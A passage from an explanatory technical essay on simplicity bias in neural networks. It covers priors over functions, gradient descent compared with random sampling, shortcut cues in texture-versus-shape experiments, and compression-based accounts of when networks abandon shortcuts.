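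The formula gives an upper bound on a function's probability, and some simple functions fall far below it. Mingard and colleagues tested a smaller system with five inputs and a function that outputs 1 when the last two inputs are equal, so its output string is 1001 repeated eight times. This string has a low Lempel–Ziv score, yet the function never appeared in 100 million draws. Networks trained on half of the possible inputs also did not generalise well on it. Mingard and colleagues argue that such functions have little probability in total, so they hardly affect the overall pattern. But these functions show that a network's preferences differ from a preference for low Lempel–Ziv scores.

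### Why a nearly flat P(K) matters

A preference for simple functions might seem to be enough to make a network choose one, but complex functions are also far more numerous. The number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. To see which effect is larger, we add up the probabilities of all functions that have the same complexity:

**P(K) = Σ P(f), over all functions f with K(f) = K**

P(K) is the chance that a random network expresses some function of complexity K. Suppose the chance of expressing a particular function f, P(f), is proportional to 2^(−K). When K increases by 20 bits, there are about a million times as many functions, but each is about a millionth as likely. The two effects cancel and P(K) is flat, so a random network is as likely to express a simple function as a complex one.

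If the preference is slightly weaker, with P(f) proportional to 2^(−0.9K), then P(K) grows as 2^(0.1K), and complexity 100 is about a thousand times as likely as complexity 0. If the exponent is −0.5K, it is about 10¹⁵ times as likely. In both cases, each simple function is still much more probable than each complex one, but the network almost always expresses a complex function because there are so many more of them.

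Mingard and colleagues found that P(K) was nearly flat for ReLU networks and for other networks with ordinary initial weights. The abstract of the published version says that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions, which is more than this measurement can support. The Lempel–Ziv score stretches parts of the complexity scale, and this changes how flat a distribution looks. But only a very severe distortion could make exponential growth look flat, so the claim of approximate cancellation is much safer than the claim of exact cancellation.

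A flat P(K) also allows a network to learn complex functions. If the training data rule out every simple function, this prior still assigns a fair amount of probability to the complex functions that fit. A much stronger preference for simplicity would make these functions very hard to find.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

Measuring a preference in untrained networks does not prove that it helps trained networks generalise, because some other property could be responsible. The 2018 study could not settle this, because nobody could change the simplicity bias of a ReLU network much. If a ReLU network has no constant offsets, multiplying all its weights by the same positive number rescales the output but does not change its sign, so the label stays the same.

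Mingard and colleagues instead used tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. With tanh, the spread of the initial weights, σ_w, controls how biased the network is. When the spread is large, each layer of a deep network pushes similar inputs further apart, until their outputs are practically unrelated. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. In the limit of infinite depth, infinite width and very large weights, every function becomes equally probable, so the network has no bias.

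The researchers compared σ_w = 1, where the prior closely resembles that of a ReLU network, with σ_w = 8, which is far from normal practice. Even at σ_w = 8, the preference for simplicity is strong. They estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is only about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions is still very improbable. P(K) rises steeply with complexity, and a random network at this setting almost always expresses a complex function.

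They then trained networks at both settings on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. For each target function, they trained 1,000 networks from different random starting weights.

On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 made significantly more errors on the unseen inputs than those with σ_w = 1. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both kinds of network did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target. With σ_w = 1, the function that training most often returned was typically simpler than the target, whereas networks with σ_w = 8 typically returned a more complex one.

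Another experiment trained learners on 100 of the 128 inputs and discarded every learned function whose complexity score exceeded a cap. For the learner with no bias, error rose steadily as the cap was raised beyond the target's complexity, because more bad functions became available. Raising the cap made little difference for networks with σ_w = 1, since they rarely learned complex functions. In 10,000 samples, every function these networks learned scored about 70 or lower, while every function learned by networks with σ_w = 8 scored about 70 or higher.

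By the no-free-lunch theorem, better results on simple targets must be offset by worse results on others. For example, the standard network did worse than random guessing on parity with five inputs and half of the cases for training. With seven inputs and 100 of 128 cases for training, it generalised well, so more data can override the bias even for parity.

### Images, other activation functions and transformers

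Image classifiers have too many possible inputs to list their outputs as a string, so Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, the share of images whose label would change if the pixels changed slightly. A high ratio means the boundaries between classes are tightly packed. They trained plain networks of up to 10 layers on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Larger initial weights and more layers led to more errors on new images. On MNIST, larger initial weights also made complex functions much more probable before training.

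When the researchers randomised a quarter or half of the training labels, which made the target more complex, the advantage of the networks with the stronger simplicity bias shrank, as it had on the binary inputs. The evidence here is weaker because the networks were too large for the researchers to calculate how the prior and the data combine, so the argument relies on the resemblance to the small system.

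The experiments with tanh show that neural networks do not automatically have a simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Damien Teney and colleagues made this argument more generally by sampling untrained networks with a range of designs. They found that the preference for simple functions depends on components such as ReLU, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's values to a standard range). Other choices produce networks that favour complex functions. They also found that transformers, the design behind today's language models, inherit these properties from their components.

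In 2022, Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues measured the sensitivity of functions expressed by transformers. Mingard and colleagues report that the study found random transformers express functions much less sensitive than functions picked at random, and that sensitivity agreed well with other complexity measures. This fits the result that untrained GPT-2 models produce repetitive sequences far more often than chance. All these tests used short binary inputs or outputs. But a language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of possible next pieces of text, after inputs that can run to many pages, and none of the proxies above gives a complete score for such a function.

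### The referees' objections

In the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature Communications*, one referee rejected the whole approach, arguing that seven binary inputs and 10 layers of 40 units are "extremely unrealistic" and that nobody uses such a network in practice. The researchers replied that physicists learned about magnetism from the Ising model, which is far simpler than any real magnet, and that the puzzle already arises in their small system because an astronomical number of functions fit the training data. The referee was not persuaded, and in their next reply the researchers added a test with 128 binary inputs. Ordinary networks again generalised on simple functions but not on complex ones, and networks with slightly larger initial weights did not generalise at all.

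The larger test shows that the effect is not limited to tiny systems. It is weaker evidence that simplicity explains the success of large models on real data. Binary functions are useful here because the experimenter can choose how simple the target is, but researchers working with photographs or text have to show separately that the target is simple on the same measure.

Another referee doubted that there was still a puzzle to solve. Very wide networks behave like kernel methods, an older family of techniques that predict the label of a new case from its similarity to the training cases. Mathematicians can already calculate a kernel method's error on new cases from how well its built-in functions match the target. The researchers agreed that these calculations predict the size of the error, but said that they do not explain why the match is good or bad. They argued that explaining this requires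 looking at all the functions the network could have learned but did not. The distinction is fair, and it convinced the referee, who recommended publication.

The same referee asked why the experiments had used only σ_w values of 1 or more. The researchers added smaller values and found that P(K) stayed roughly flat below 1. For networks with 10 layers, P(K) began to tilt noticeably only at a σ_w of about 1.5. The near-cancellation therefore does not depend on one exact spread of the weights.

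Another reply in the file raises the problem that larger initial weights could harm generalisation in some way unrelated to simplicity. ReLU networks offer a check, because their prior hardly changes with σ_w. When the researchers trained ReLU networks with cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classification, the networks still generalised well at large σ_w, as we would expect if the simplicity bias were what mattered. With squared error, generalisation became worse at large σ_w for both ReLU and tanh networks. The researchers attribute the difference to the scale of the last layer's weights, which matters more under squared error. Varying σ_w is therefore an imperfect test of the bias, because it can affect generalisation without changing the prior much. The main comparison used cross-entropy, where the ReLU check supports the researchers' interpretation.

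Louis, the study's senior researcher, also says the result cannot explain why some network designs do better than others on particular data. In the University of Oxford's *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor*, he suggests that many of these differences come from further biases that reflect symmetries in the data, such as the way convolutional networks treat shifted images alike. A plain network and a convolutional one can both favour simple functions and still learn different ones from the same photographs.

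## Comparing random sampling with gradient training

A trained network's preference for simple functions could come from its architecture, from gradient descent or from both, and the source affects how the preference can be changed. If most of the weight settings that fit the data express simple functions, another training algorithm will probably find simple functions too, so the activation function or some other part of the design has to change. If gradient descent finds unusual settings, changing the algorithm or its starting point could be enough.

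### Gradient descent and small weights

Linear regression shows clearly how gradient descent can add its own bias. Suppose a model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, y = 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit this example perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2).

In this example, gradient descent starts with weights (0, 0). The squared error falls fastest in the direction of the input, (1, 2), so each step adds the step size times the error times (1, 2) to the weights. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives weights of (0.5, 1), which predict 2.5, and the second gives (0.75, 1.5), which predict 3.75. The error halves each time, and the weights approach (1, 2).

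Of all the perfect fits, (1, 2) has the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The sum is 5 for (1, 2), 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). Every other solution equals (1, 2) plus a multiple of (2, −1). These two vectors are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem every other solution has a larger norm. The same argument works for any number of weights. Starting from zero, gradient descent only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and the only perfect fit that can be built this way is the one with the smallest norm.

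Neither the model nor the error measure favors small weights. Gradient descent ends at the solution closest to its starting point, so the result depends on where it starts. From (4, 0), it ends at (4.2, 0.4).

Random search draws both weights uniformly between −5 and 5 and keeps the pairs that fit almost exactly. These pairs spread out along the whole line of solutions. For a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, their predictions range from −5 to 5, while gradient descent from zero always predicts 1. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the algorithm.

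A solution with a smaller norm is not simpler on every measure. The solution (5, 0) has a larger norm than (1, 2), but it is simpler if we count the inputs a rule uses, because it ignores x₂. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved a related result for classification in 2018. When a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training example.

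### Learning simple structure first

Networks with hidden layers also tend to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly oscillating ones, which is called spectral bias. As *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) explains, an infinitely wide network behaves like a kernel method whose kernel depends on the architecture and the initial weights. The kernel splits the target into components, and gradient descent reduces the error in each at its own rate. With common architectures, the error shrinks fastest in the simple components. For example, if the error in a slow wave shrinks by 10 per cent per step and the error in a fast wave by 0.1 per cent, then after 50 steps about 0.5 per cent of the slow wave's error remains, compared with 95 per cent of the fast wave's. The bias here comes from both the architecture, which sets the rates, and gradient descent, which learns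 the components with faster rates first.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, study a more abrupt version of this. Training error sometimes stays flat for a long time, drops suddenly and then goes flat again. During the flat stretches, the weights are near a saddle point, where the slope is almost zero but some directions still lead down. They measure simplicity by the number of effective units, the smallest number of neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads that a network of the same design needs to express the function.

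If two units in a layer have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical, so a wide network can behave like a narrow one throughout training. The best weights for the narrow network also give a point in the wide network where the loss has zero slope, usually a saddle. Training can then move from a saddle with one effective unit to a saddle with two, and so on. It stops changing the weights once the network fits the data, because no error remains.

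The network does not use all its units at once because some weights grow much faster than others. In a two-layer linear network with small initial weights, the weights for each input pattern grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on how strongly the pattern correlates with the outputs. Suppose the strongest correlation is twice as strong as the next, and all weights start at about 0.001. By the time the weights for the strongest pattern reach 1, those for the next are only at about 0.03. In a simplified form of attention, the gap develops between units instead, because larger units grow faster. In the simplest version, each unit grows at a rate equal to its own square. By the time a unit that starts at 0.01 reaches 1, one that starts at 0.005 has only reached about 0.01.

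This account requires training to start near an effectively narrow network, which usually means with small weights. Networks with large random initial weights generally skip the stages, and tanh networks probably don't go through them in general. The stages also depend on the data, since a linear network learns all the patterns together if they are equally strong. The analysis of training covers only two-layer networks, and parts of it are heuristic. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves a related result for deeper networks with small initial weights. The best direction for leaving the saddle at zero has a low-rank bias in the deeper layers, which means that one pattern of weights dominates there.

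### The volume hypothesis

Researchers first attributed simplicity bias mainly to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. According to *SimBa* (2024), a paper on network design for reinforcement learning, researchers thought the noise in these estimates steered training towards flat regions and simpler functions, but recent studies attribute more of the bias to the architecture. One reason is that very different algorithms give similar results. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compared 11 gradient-based training methods with two gradient-free ones, and all of them generalised far better than a linear model.

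In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that generalise badly. Under this volume hypothesis, gradient descent finds settings that generalise well because they are far more common, and almost any other method of fitting the data would find them too.

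They tested this with a deliberately crude algorithm called guess-and-check. It draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and redraws them all until the network classifies every training example correctly. This amounts to sampling functions from the prior and discarding those that contradict the data.

Guess-and-check is extremely slow. With two classes, a random function fits 16 examples once in 65,536 tries and 32 examples once in about 4 billion. Chiang and colleagues therefore used only 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and a small convolutional network called LeNet with more than 10,000 weights. This network can classify all the training images correctly and still get 10,000 test images wrong, so fitting the training images did not guarantee good test accuracy. Yet Chiang and colleagues found that guess-and-check reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

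However, that result depends on how Chiang and colleagues made the comparison. They rescaled each network's weights to a standard size and compared only networks with similar training loss. Loss is a finer measure than the number of errors, and it keeps falling as a network classifies the training examples more decisively. They state in their slides that without this step SGD "would perform much much better", because most networks found by guessing have higher loss. Matching on loss tests whether SGD improves generalisation in some way other than by reaching low loss. If SGD improves generalisation by reaching low loss, this comparison would not show it.

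### A flaw in the starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem with Chiang and colleagues' experiments, which started SGD from weights between −1 and 1, a much larger range than normal. Large weights produce large outputs, so once a network classifies every training example correctly, its loss is close to zero and the gradients almost vanish. Training effectively stops there, with the decision boundary still very close to some examples.

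Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNet networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on test images when it started from the large initial weights, compared with 82.8 per cent for guess-and-check. SGD averaged 96.3 per cent when it started from initial weights of the usual size.

Rescaling the weights of these ReLU networks does not change the labels they assign, so the prior over functions is the same in both runs, and the gain of almost 13 percentage points must come from what SGD does after it starts. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted the training data perfectly, and nearly all of them improved on test images. So in this setting, the networks that generalise best make up only a small part of those that fit the training data.

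Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of the networks. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, while guess-and-check gave about the same accuracy at every width. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser, which finds larger margins in wider networks. Extra layers reduced the accuracy of guess-and-check and either reduced the accuracy of SGD or left it unchanged, so they attribute this harm to the architecture.

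Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helps guess-and-check too. Peleg and Hein reproduced this when they compared networks with similar loss and rescaled the weights in the same way. With a different rescaling, based on how sharply a network's output changes with its input, the trend reversed. They therefore relied on plain test accuracy, which needs no rescaling. Their objection seems to refute the claim that random sampling matches SGD in these experiments, but the experiments cover only two classes and at most 32 training images.

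### Evidence from larger datasets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used a method from physics, treating each weight as a particle moving along a line, to estimate entropy in networks with up to 1 million weights. The entropy of a state is the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test performance, so random sampling is likely to hit a high-entropy state.

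At low training loss, the high-entropy states generally did better on test data than the states SGD reached. On this evidence, gradient descent does not improve generalisation and sometimes makes it worse. Yang and colleagues found that the high-entropy states had a larger advantage in narrower networks, and in one of their examples the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough. The related paper *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports an even larger advantage in networks that generalise only long after they have memorised their training data.

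### Counting the networks that fit

Peleg and Hein had used very small training sets, and Yang and colleagues much larger ones. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied training sets of intermediate size, on problems with ten classes and up to 600 training images. Guess-and-check would be impractical here, since a random function fits 600 images with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

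They used networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1, so that the number of possible networks is finite. The smallest had 75,958 weights and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. The aim was to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings that classify A training images correctly and have test accuracy Q. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed in 2001, does this with a random walk:

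1. Start with the same estimate of g for every combination of A and Q.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine, and work out the new values A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, go back to the previous weights.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and record the visit.
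5. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f with its square root, clear the record of visits and continue. Stop when f is extremely close to 1.

Suppose there are ten times as many networks with 70 per cent test accuracy as with 75 per cent. An ordinary random walk would spend ten times as long among the 70 per cent networks. Step 3 counteracts this by accepting moves from the rarer group to the more common one only a tenth of the time. If the walk then visits each group equally often, the ratios between the estimates of g are about right. The method gives only the relative numbers of networks, which are enough for the comparison.

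For networks that fit every training image, g had a sharp peak at one test accuracy, so a network drawn at random from them would almost certainly have an accuracy near that peak. Pakman and colleagues could therefore use g to predict how well guess-and-check would do without running it.

They compared this figure with the result of gradient training by a method that produces binary weights. With their base network on MNIST, random sampling reached 28.5 per cent and gradient descent 58.7 per cent after 30 training images. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent. The table shows gradient training's lead over random sampling in percentage points. Gradient descent (GD) used the whole training set at each step, and SGD used a tenth or more of it. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing.

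| Dataset and network | GD, 30 images | GD, 300 | GD, 600 | SGD, 30 images | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
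| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

The lead shrank in all twelve comparisons as the number of images rose from 30 to 300. Between 300 and 600 images, it grew again in four of them: the deeper network on MNIST with both methods, and the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST with SGD. These increases are small compared with the variation between training runs, but so are some of the decreases.

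Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate, which would reconcile the earlier studies. The accuracy gap between random sampling and gradient descent does shrink in percentage points, but such gaps tend to shrink anyway as both methods approach 100 per cent. With more data, the ratio of their error rates rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. For the base network on MNIST, for example, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. So whether gradient descent loses its advantage as data grow depends on the dataset and on how one measures the advantage.

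Gradient training also outperformed random sampling in every comparison in the table, so the experiments never reached the situation that Yang and colleagues describe, in which typical solutions outperform those from SGD. The amount of data may explain the disagreement, but the studies also differ in their tasks and in whether weights can take any value. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that binary weights and moderate-sized networks differ from normal practice. With binary weights, every network of a given design has the same norm, so a preference for finished networks with small norms cannot explain why gradient descent did better.

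### Volume and simplicity

Pakman and colleagues also argue that the volume hypothesis is a consequence of simplicity bias, not an alternative to it. Whether a network generalises well depends on the cases it is later given, so the weights alone cannot explain why good solutions take up most of the space. A prior that favours simple functions can explain this if the target is simple. If one random network in a million computes the target function, guess-and-check needs at most a million tries on average. It is then in effect choosing from about a million candidates, so the Occam bound applies roughly as it would to a rule with a 20-bit codeword.

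It is harder to say which architectures make this volume large. Peleg and Hein found that width made no difference to random sampling, whereas Pakman and colleagues found that it helped in five of six comparisons. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that width hurts random sampling in matrix factorisation, a simplified setting in which the learner builds a table of numbers by multiplying several other tables together. Extra depth helps in that setting. Depth also helped in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), which studied a small network that had to tell spirals apart, but it hurt in Peleg and Hein's experiments and had mixed effects in Pakman and colleagues' experiments.

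There is therefore no general rule for choosing a network's width or depth to change its bias. Changing the size of the initial weights is more dependable in ReLU networks, although the larger weights in Peleg and Hein's experiment only made generalisation worse. Switching from one standard optimiser to another may have little effect. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments in which several features each predicted the label perfectly, but the networks relied only on the simplest one, even with different optimisers, architectures and activation functions.

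## Experiments where a simple cue competes with a reliable one

A network that tells swans from bears could be using colour or shape. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs does not show which, because the two cues nearly always agree. Photographs of polar bears separate the cues, since a polar bear is white like a swan but shaped like a bear. Experimenters create such cases deliberately by training a network on data in which two cues predict the label, then separating the cues at test time to see which one the network's answers follow.

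A network that relies on colour will do well until the data include many polar bears. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. It is easy to learn and predicts the label in training, but it fails under distribution shift, when the data the network later handles differ from its training data.

Experimenters can separate the cues by building test examples in which the cues contradict each other, or by shuffling one cue among the test examples so that it no longer carries information about the label. If shuffling a cue reduces accuracy to chance, the network depended on it, and if accuracy stays the same, the network ignored it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) uses a finer version from research on human perception, in which two cues to the same quantity disagree slightly and the answer shows how much weight each cue gets.

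### One simple cue against 249 complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Harshay Shah and colleagues built datasets in which a cue's simplicity can be measured exactly, by counting the cuts needed to separate the two classes using that cue alone. For the simplest cue, positive examples lie above zero and negative examples below, so one cut is enough. For a five-slab cue, the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, so separating them takes four cuts.

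In one test, a single simple cue competed with 249 complex ones, and every cue predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 249 complex cues had no effect. Yet when the researchers removed the simple cue, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex ones and reached 100 per cent accuracy.

The same thing happened with images. The researchers stacked handwritten digits on top of photographs, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when the photograph was the only cue.

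Relying on a perfect cue does no harm until the data change, so the researchers made the simple cue uninformative for a tenth of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95 per cent. The competing seven-slab cues were still perfect. The networks still used only the simple cue and scored about 95 per cent on test data. They scored between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent on the training data, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a cue that accounted for them. Adjusting the settings of gradient descent did not help, and neither combining several networks nor adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause mistakes) led them to use the complex cues.

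These networks also had much smaller margins than they could have. A classifier that combines all the cues keeps the two classes further apart, so an attacker has to change many parts of the input to flip its answer. For a simplified dataset, Shah and colleagues proved that gradient descent puts nearly all the weight on the simple cue even when this makes the margin much smaller. So the result that gradient descent finds the largest margin for linear classifiers does not extend to these networks.

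Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" has no general and rigorous definition. These experiments therefore use artificial datasets in which the cues are easy to tell apart, such as images that stack a digit and a photograph.

### Texture against shape

The best-known conflict experiment is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). It used 1,280 images made from photographs with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. One shows a cat with elephant skin. Human observers and four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet sorted the images into 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all that match either the shape or the texture.

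| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Networks trained on ImageNet prefer texture partly because texture is enough to classify most of the photographs. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70 per cent of them. Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Even after training on these pictures, the patch network scored only 10 per cent on them. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81 per cent. Since the architecture was the same as before, the preference for texture came at least partly from the training data. The experiment did not include a measure of simplicity, such as the number of cuts, so it does not show that networks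 prefer texture because it is simpler.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test was unfair to shape. The texture images also contained colour and pieces of outline, and the texture filled the background as well as the object. The human observers answered by clicking on silhouette icons. The point about the background seems right, since *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background raises a network's shape bias without changing the network.

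Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed out the texture, but only 28 per cent when they destroyed local shape by shuffling the pieces of a 6 × 6 grid. Humans kept 76 per cent after the same shuffling, and a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62 per cent. However, the researchers found that smoothing left about half of the texture signal, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape signal, so the standard network may depend on texture more than the 80 per cent suggests.

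The scoring causes problems too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. In practice, when convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet category, they named the shape in 4 per cent of the conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither cue.

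Kim and colleagues made a new test with separate, clearly recognisable images of shapes and textures. On a scale from 0 to 1, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one. But the new test never puts the cues in conflict, so the two numbers measure different things. A network can recognise shape well when it is the only cue and still follow texture when the two disagree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) also distinguishes the cue a network follows when cues conflict from the cue it depends on for ordinary recognition.

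### Where current vision models stand

Newer models generally favour shape more than the networks of 2018 did, but few match humans. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model. When the models had to choose from a list of categories, most had a shape bias between 53 and 74 per cent. Changing only the wording of the instructions could move the shape bias between 49 and 72 per cent. Ordinary image encoders have changed less. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that they still mostly follow texture, and that training with language guidance makes them rely more on shape.

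A model can get close to the human figure without being made larger. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the development of human sight by starting training with blurred, low-contrast, weakly coloured pictures and gradually improving them. This raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90 but somewhat reduced its accuracy. A milder version of the training raised shape bias to 0.70 and gave slightly better accuracy than normal training. In another test, a network trained this way found 36 per cent of the abstract shapes hidden in scenes, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4o and 21 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

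Much stronger models still follow simple visual cues in other tasks. *CueClash* (2026) tests whether models judge objects' positions and sizes in three dimensions or by their appearance in the flat picture. For example, an object too wide for a gap can look narrower than the gap if it is further from the camera. On questions of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 was right 96 per cent of the time when the flat picture suggested the correct answer and 61 per cent when it suggested the wrong one. When the question was whether an object would fit and the picture was misleading, it scored 33 per cent, worse than a coin flip. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored about 18 to 25 percentage points lower when the picture was misleading than when it suggested the correct answer.

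The gaps for these leading models shrank to between 4 and 6 points when the models received an overhead map or a list of coordinates instead of a picture. This suggests that they can mostly do the geometry but have trouble reading the picture. They ran at low reasoning effort, so they might do better with more. The test did not control their training data, so it cannot show how they came to rely on the flat picture.

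### When a reliable rule becomes worth its cost

None of these experiments predicts how much data it takes for a network to give up a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to calculate it. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A two-part description first specifies a model and then records the labels with the model's help. For a model p, the total length in bits is

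**L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x), summed over all training examples**

Here L(p) is the length of the model's description, and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the correct label y for the input x. Encoding a label takes about 0.15 bits if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and over 3 bits if the probability is 0.1. The labels take more bits in total as the number of examples grows, while the model's description length stays fixed.

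Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe plus 0.20 bits per example, and a reliable rule takes 1,000 bits plus 0.02 bits per example.

| Training examples | Total for the shortcut | Total for the reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 bits | 1,020 bits |
| 5,000 | 1,100 bits | 1,100 bits |
| 20,000 | 4,100 bits | 1,400 bits |

The reliable rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but needs 0.18 fewer bits per example, so a learner that minimises description length uses the shortcut until it has 900 / 0.18 = 5,000 examples and then switches to the rule. The shortcut needs 0.20 bits per example, which corresponds to being right about 97 per cent of the time, so the learner eventually drops even an accurate shortcut. If the shortcut were less accurate and needed 0.38 bits per example, the switch would come at 2,500 examples. If instead the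 reliable rule took 1,900 bits to describe, the switch would come at 10,000.

In this example, the data outweigh the learner's bias without replacing it, because even after the switch, the reliable rule takes 900 more bits to encode than the shortcut. Replacing the bias would mean changing how many bits each rule takes, for instance by learning a different activation function. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining may also do this, because a pretrained network already contains some of the structure that a complex rule needs, but their experiments used only networks that started from random weights.

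The calculation also fits the result with 249 complex cues. If the simple cue is perfect, a complex one saves no bits per example, so no amount of data makes up for its longer description. The version with a 95 per cent accurate simple cue is harder to explain, because a complex cue then saves about 0.1 bits per example. If describing the complex cue took 5,000 more bits, the switch would come only at 50,000 examples. The training sets may have been too small for the switch, even though they were large enough for learning the complex cue alone. Memorising the exceptions may also have left too little training error for gradient descent to go on learning.

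### Measuring a model's cost by how fast it learns

Applying this to a real network requires a value for L(p), which listing millions of weights would greatly overstate. Marty and colleagues instead use prequential coding, in which a sender has to transmit the labels to a receiver who has the same inputs and the same untrained network.

1. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's prediction.
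2. Both train the network on that example and use the result to encode the next label.
3. They repeat this until the receiver has all the labels. The receiver can then train the final network too, so the sender never has to transmit any weights.

The early labels take many bits to encode because the network has not learned much yet. The model's description length is the total length of the message minus the bits the labels would have taken if the final network had been available from the start. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that labels take 1 bit each for the first 100 examples, 0.4 bits for the next 200 and 0.1 bits from then on. The model's description length is then 100 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.3 = 150 bits. Retraining after every example would take far too long, so Marty and colleagues retrained only at a series of growing dataset sizes.

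On this measure, a model is simple if the network learns it from few examples. The network takes the place of the programming language, so the same rules could be more or less complex for another architecture.

### Coloured digits and watermarks

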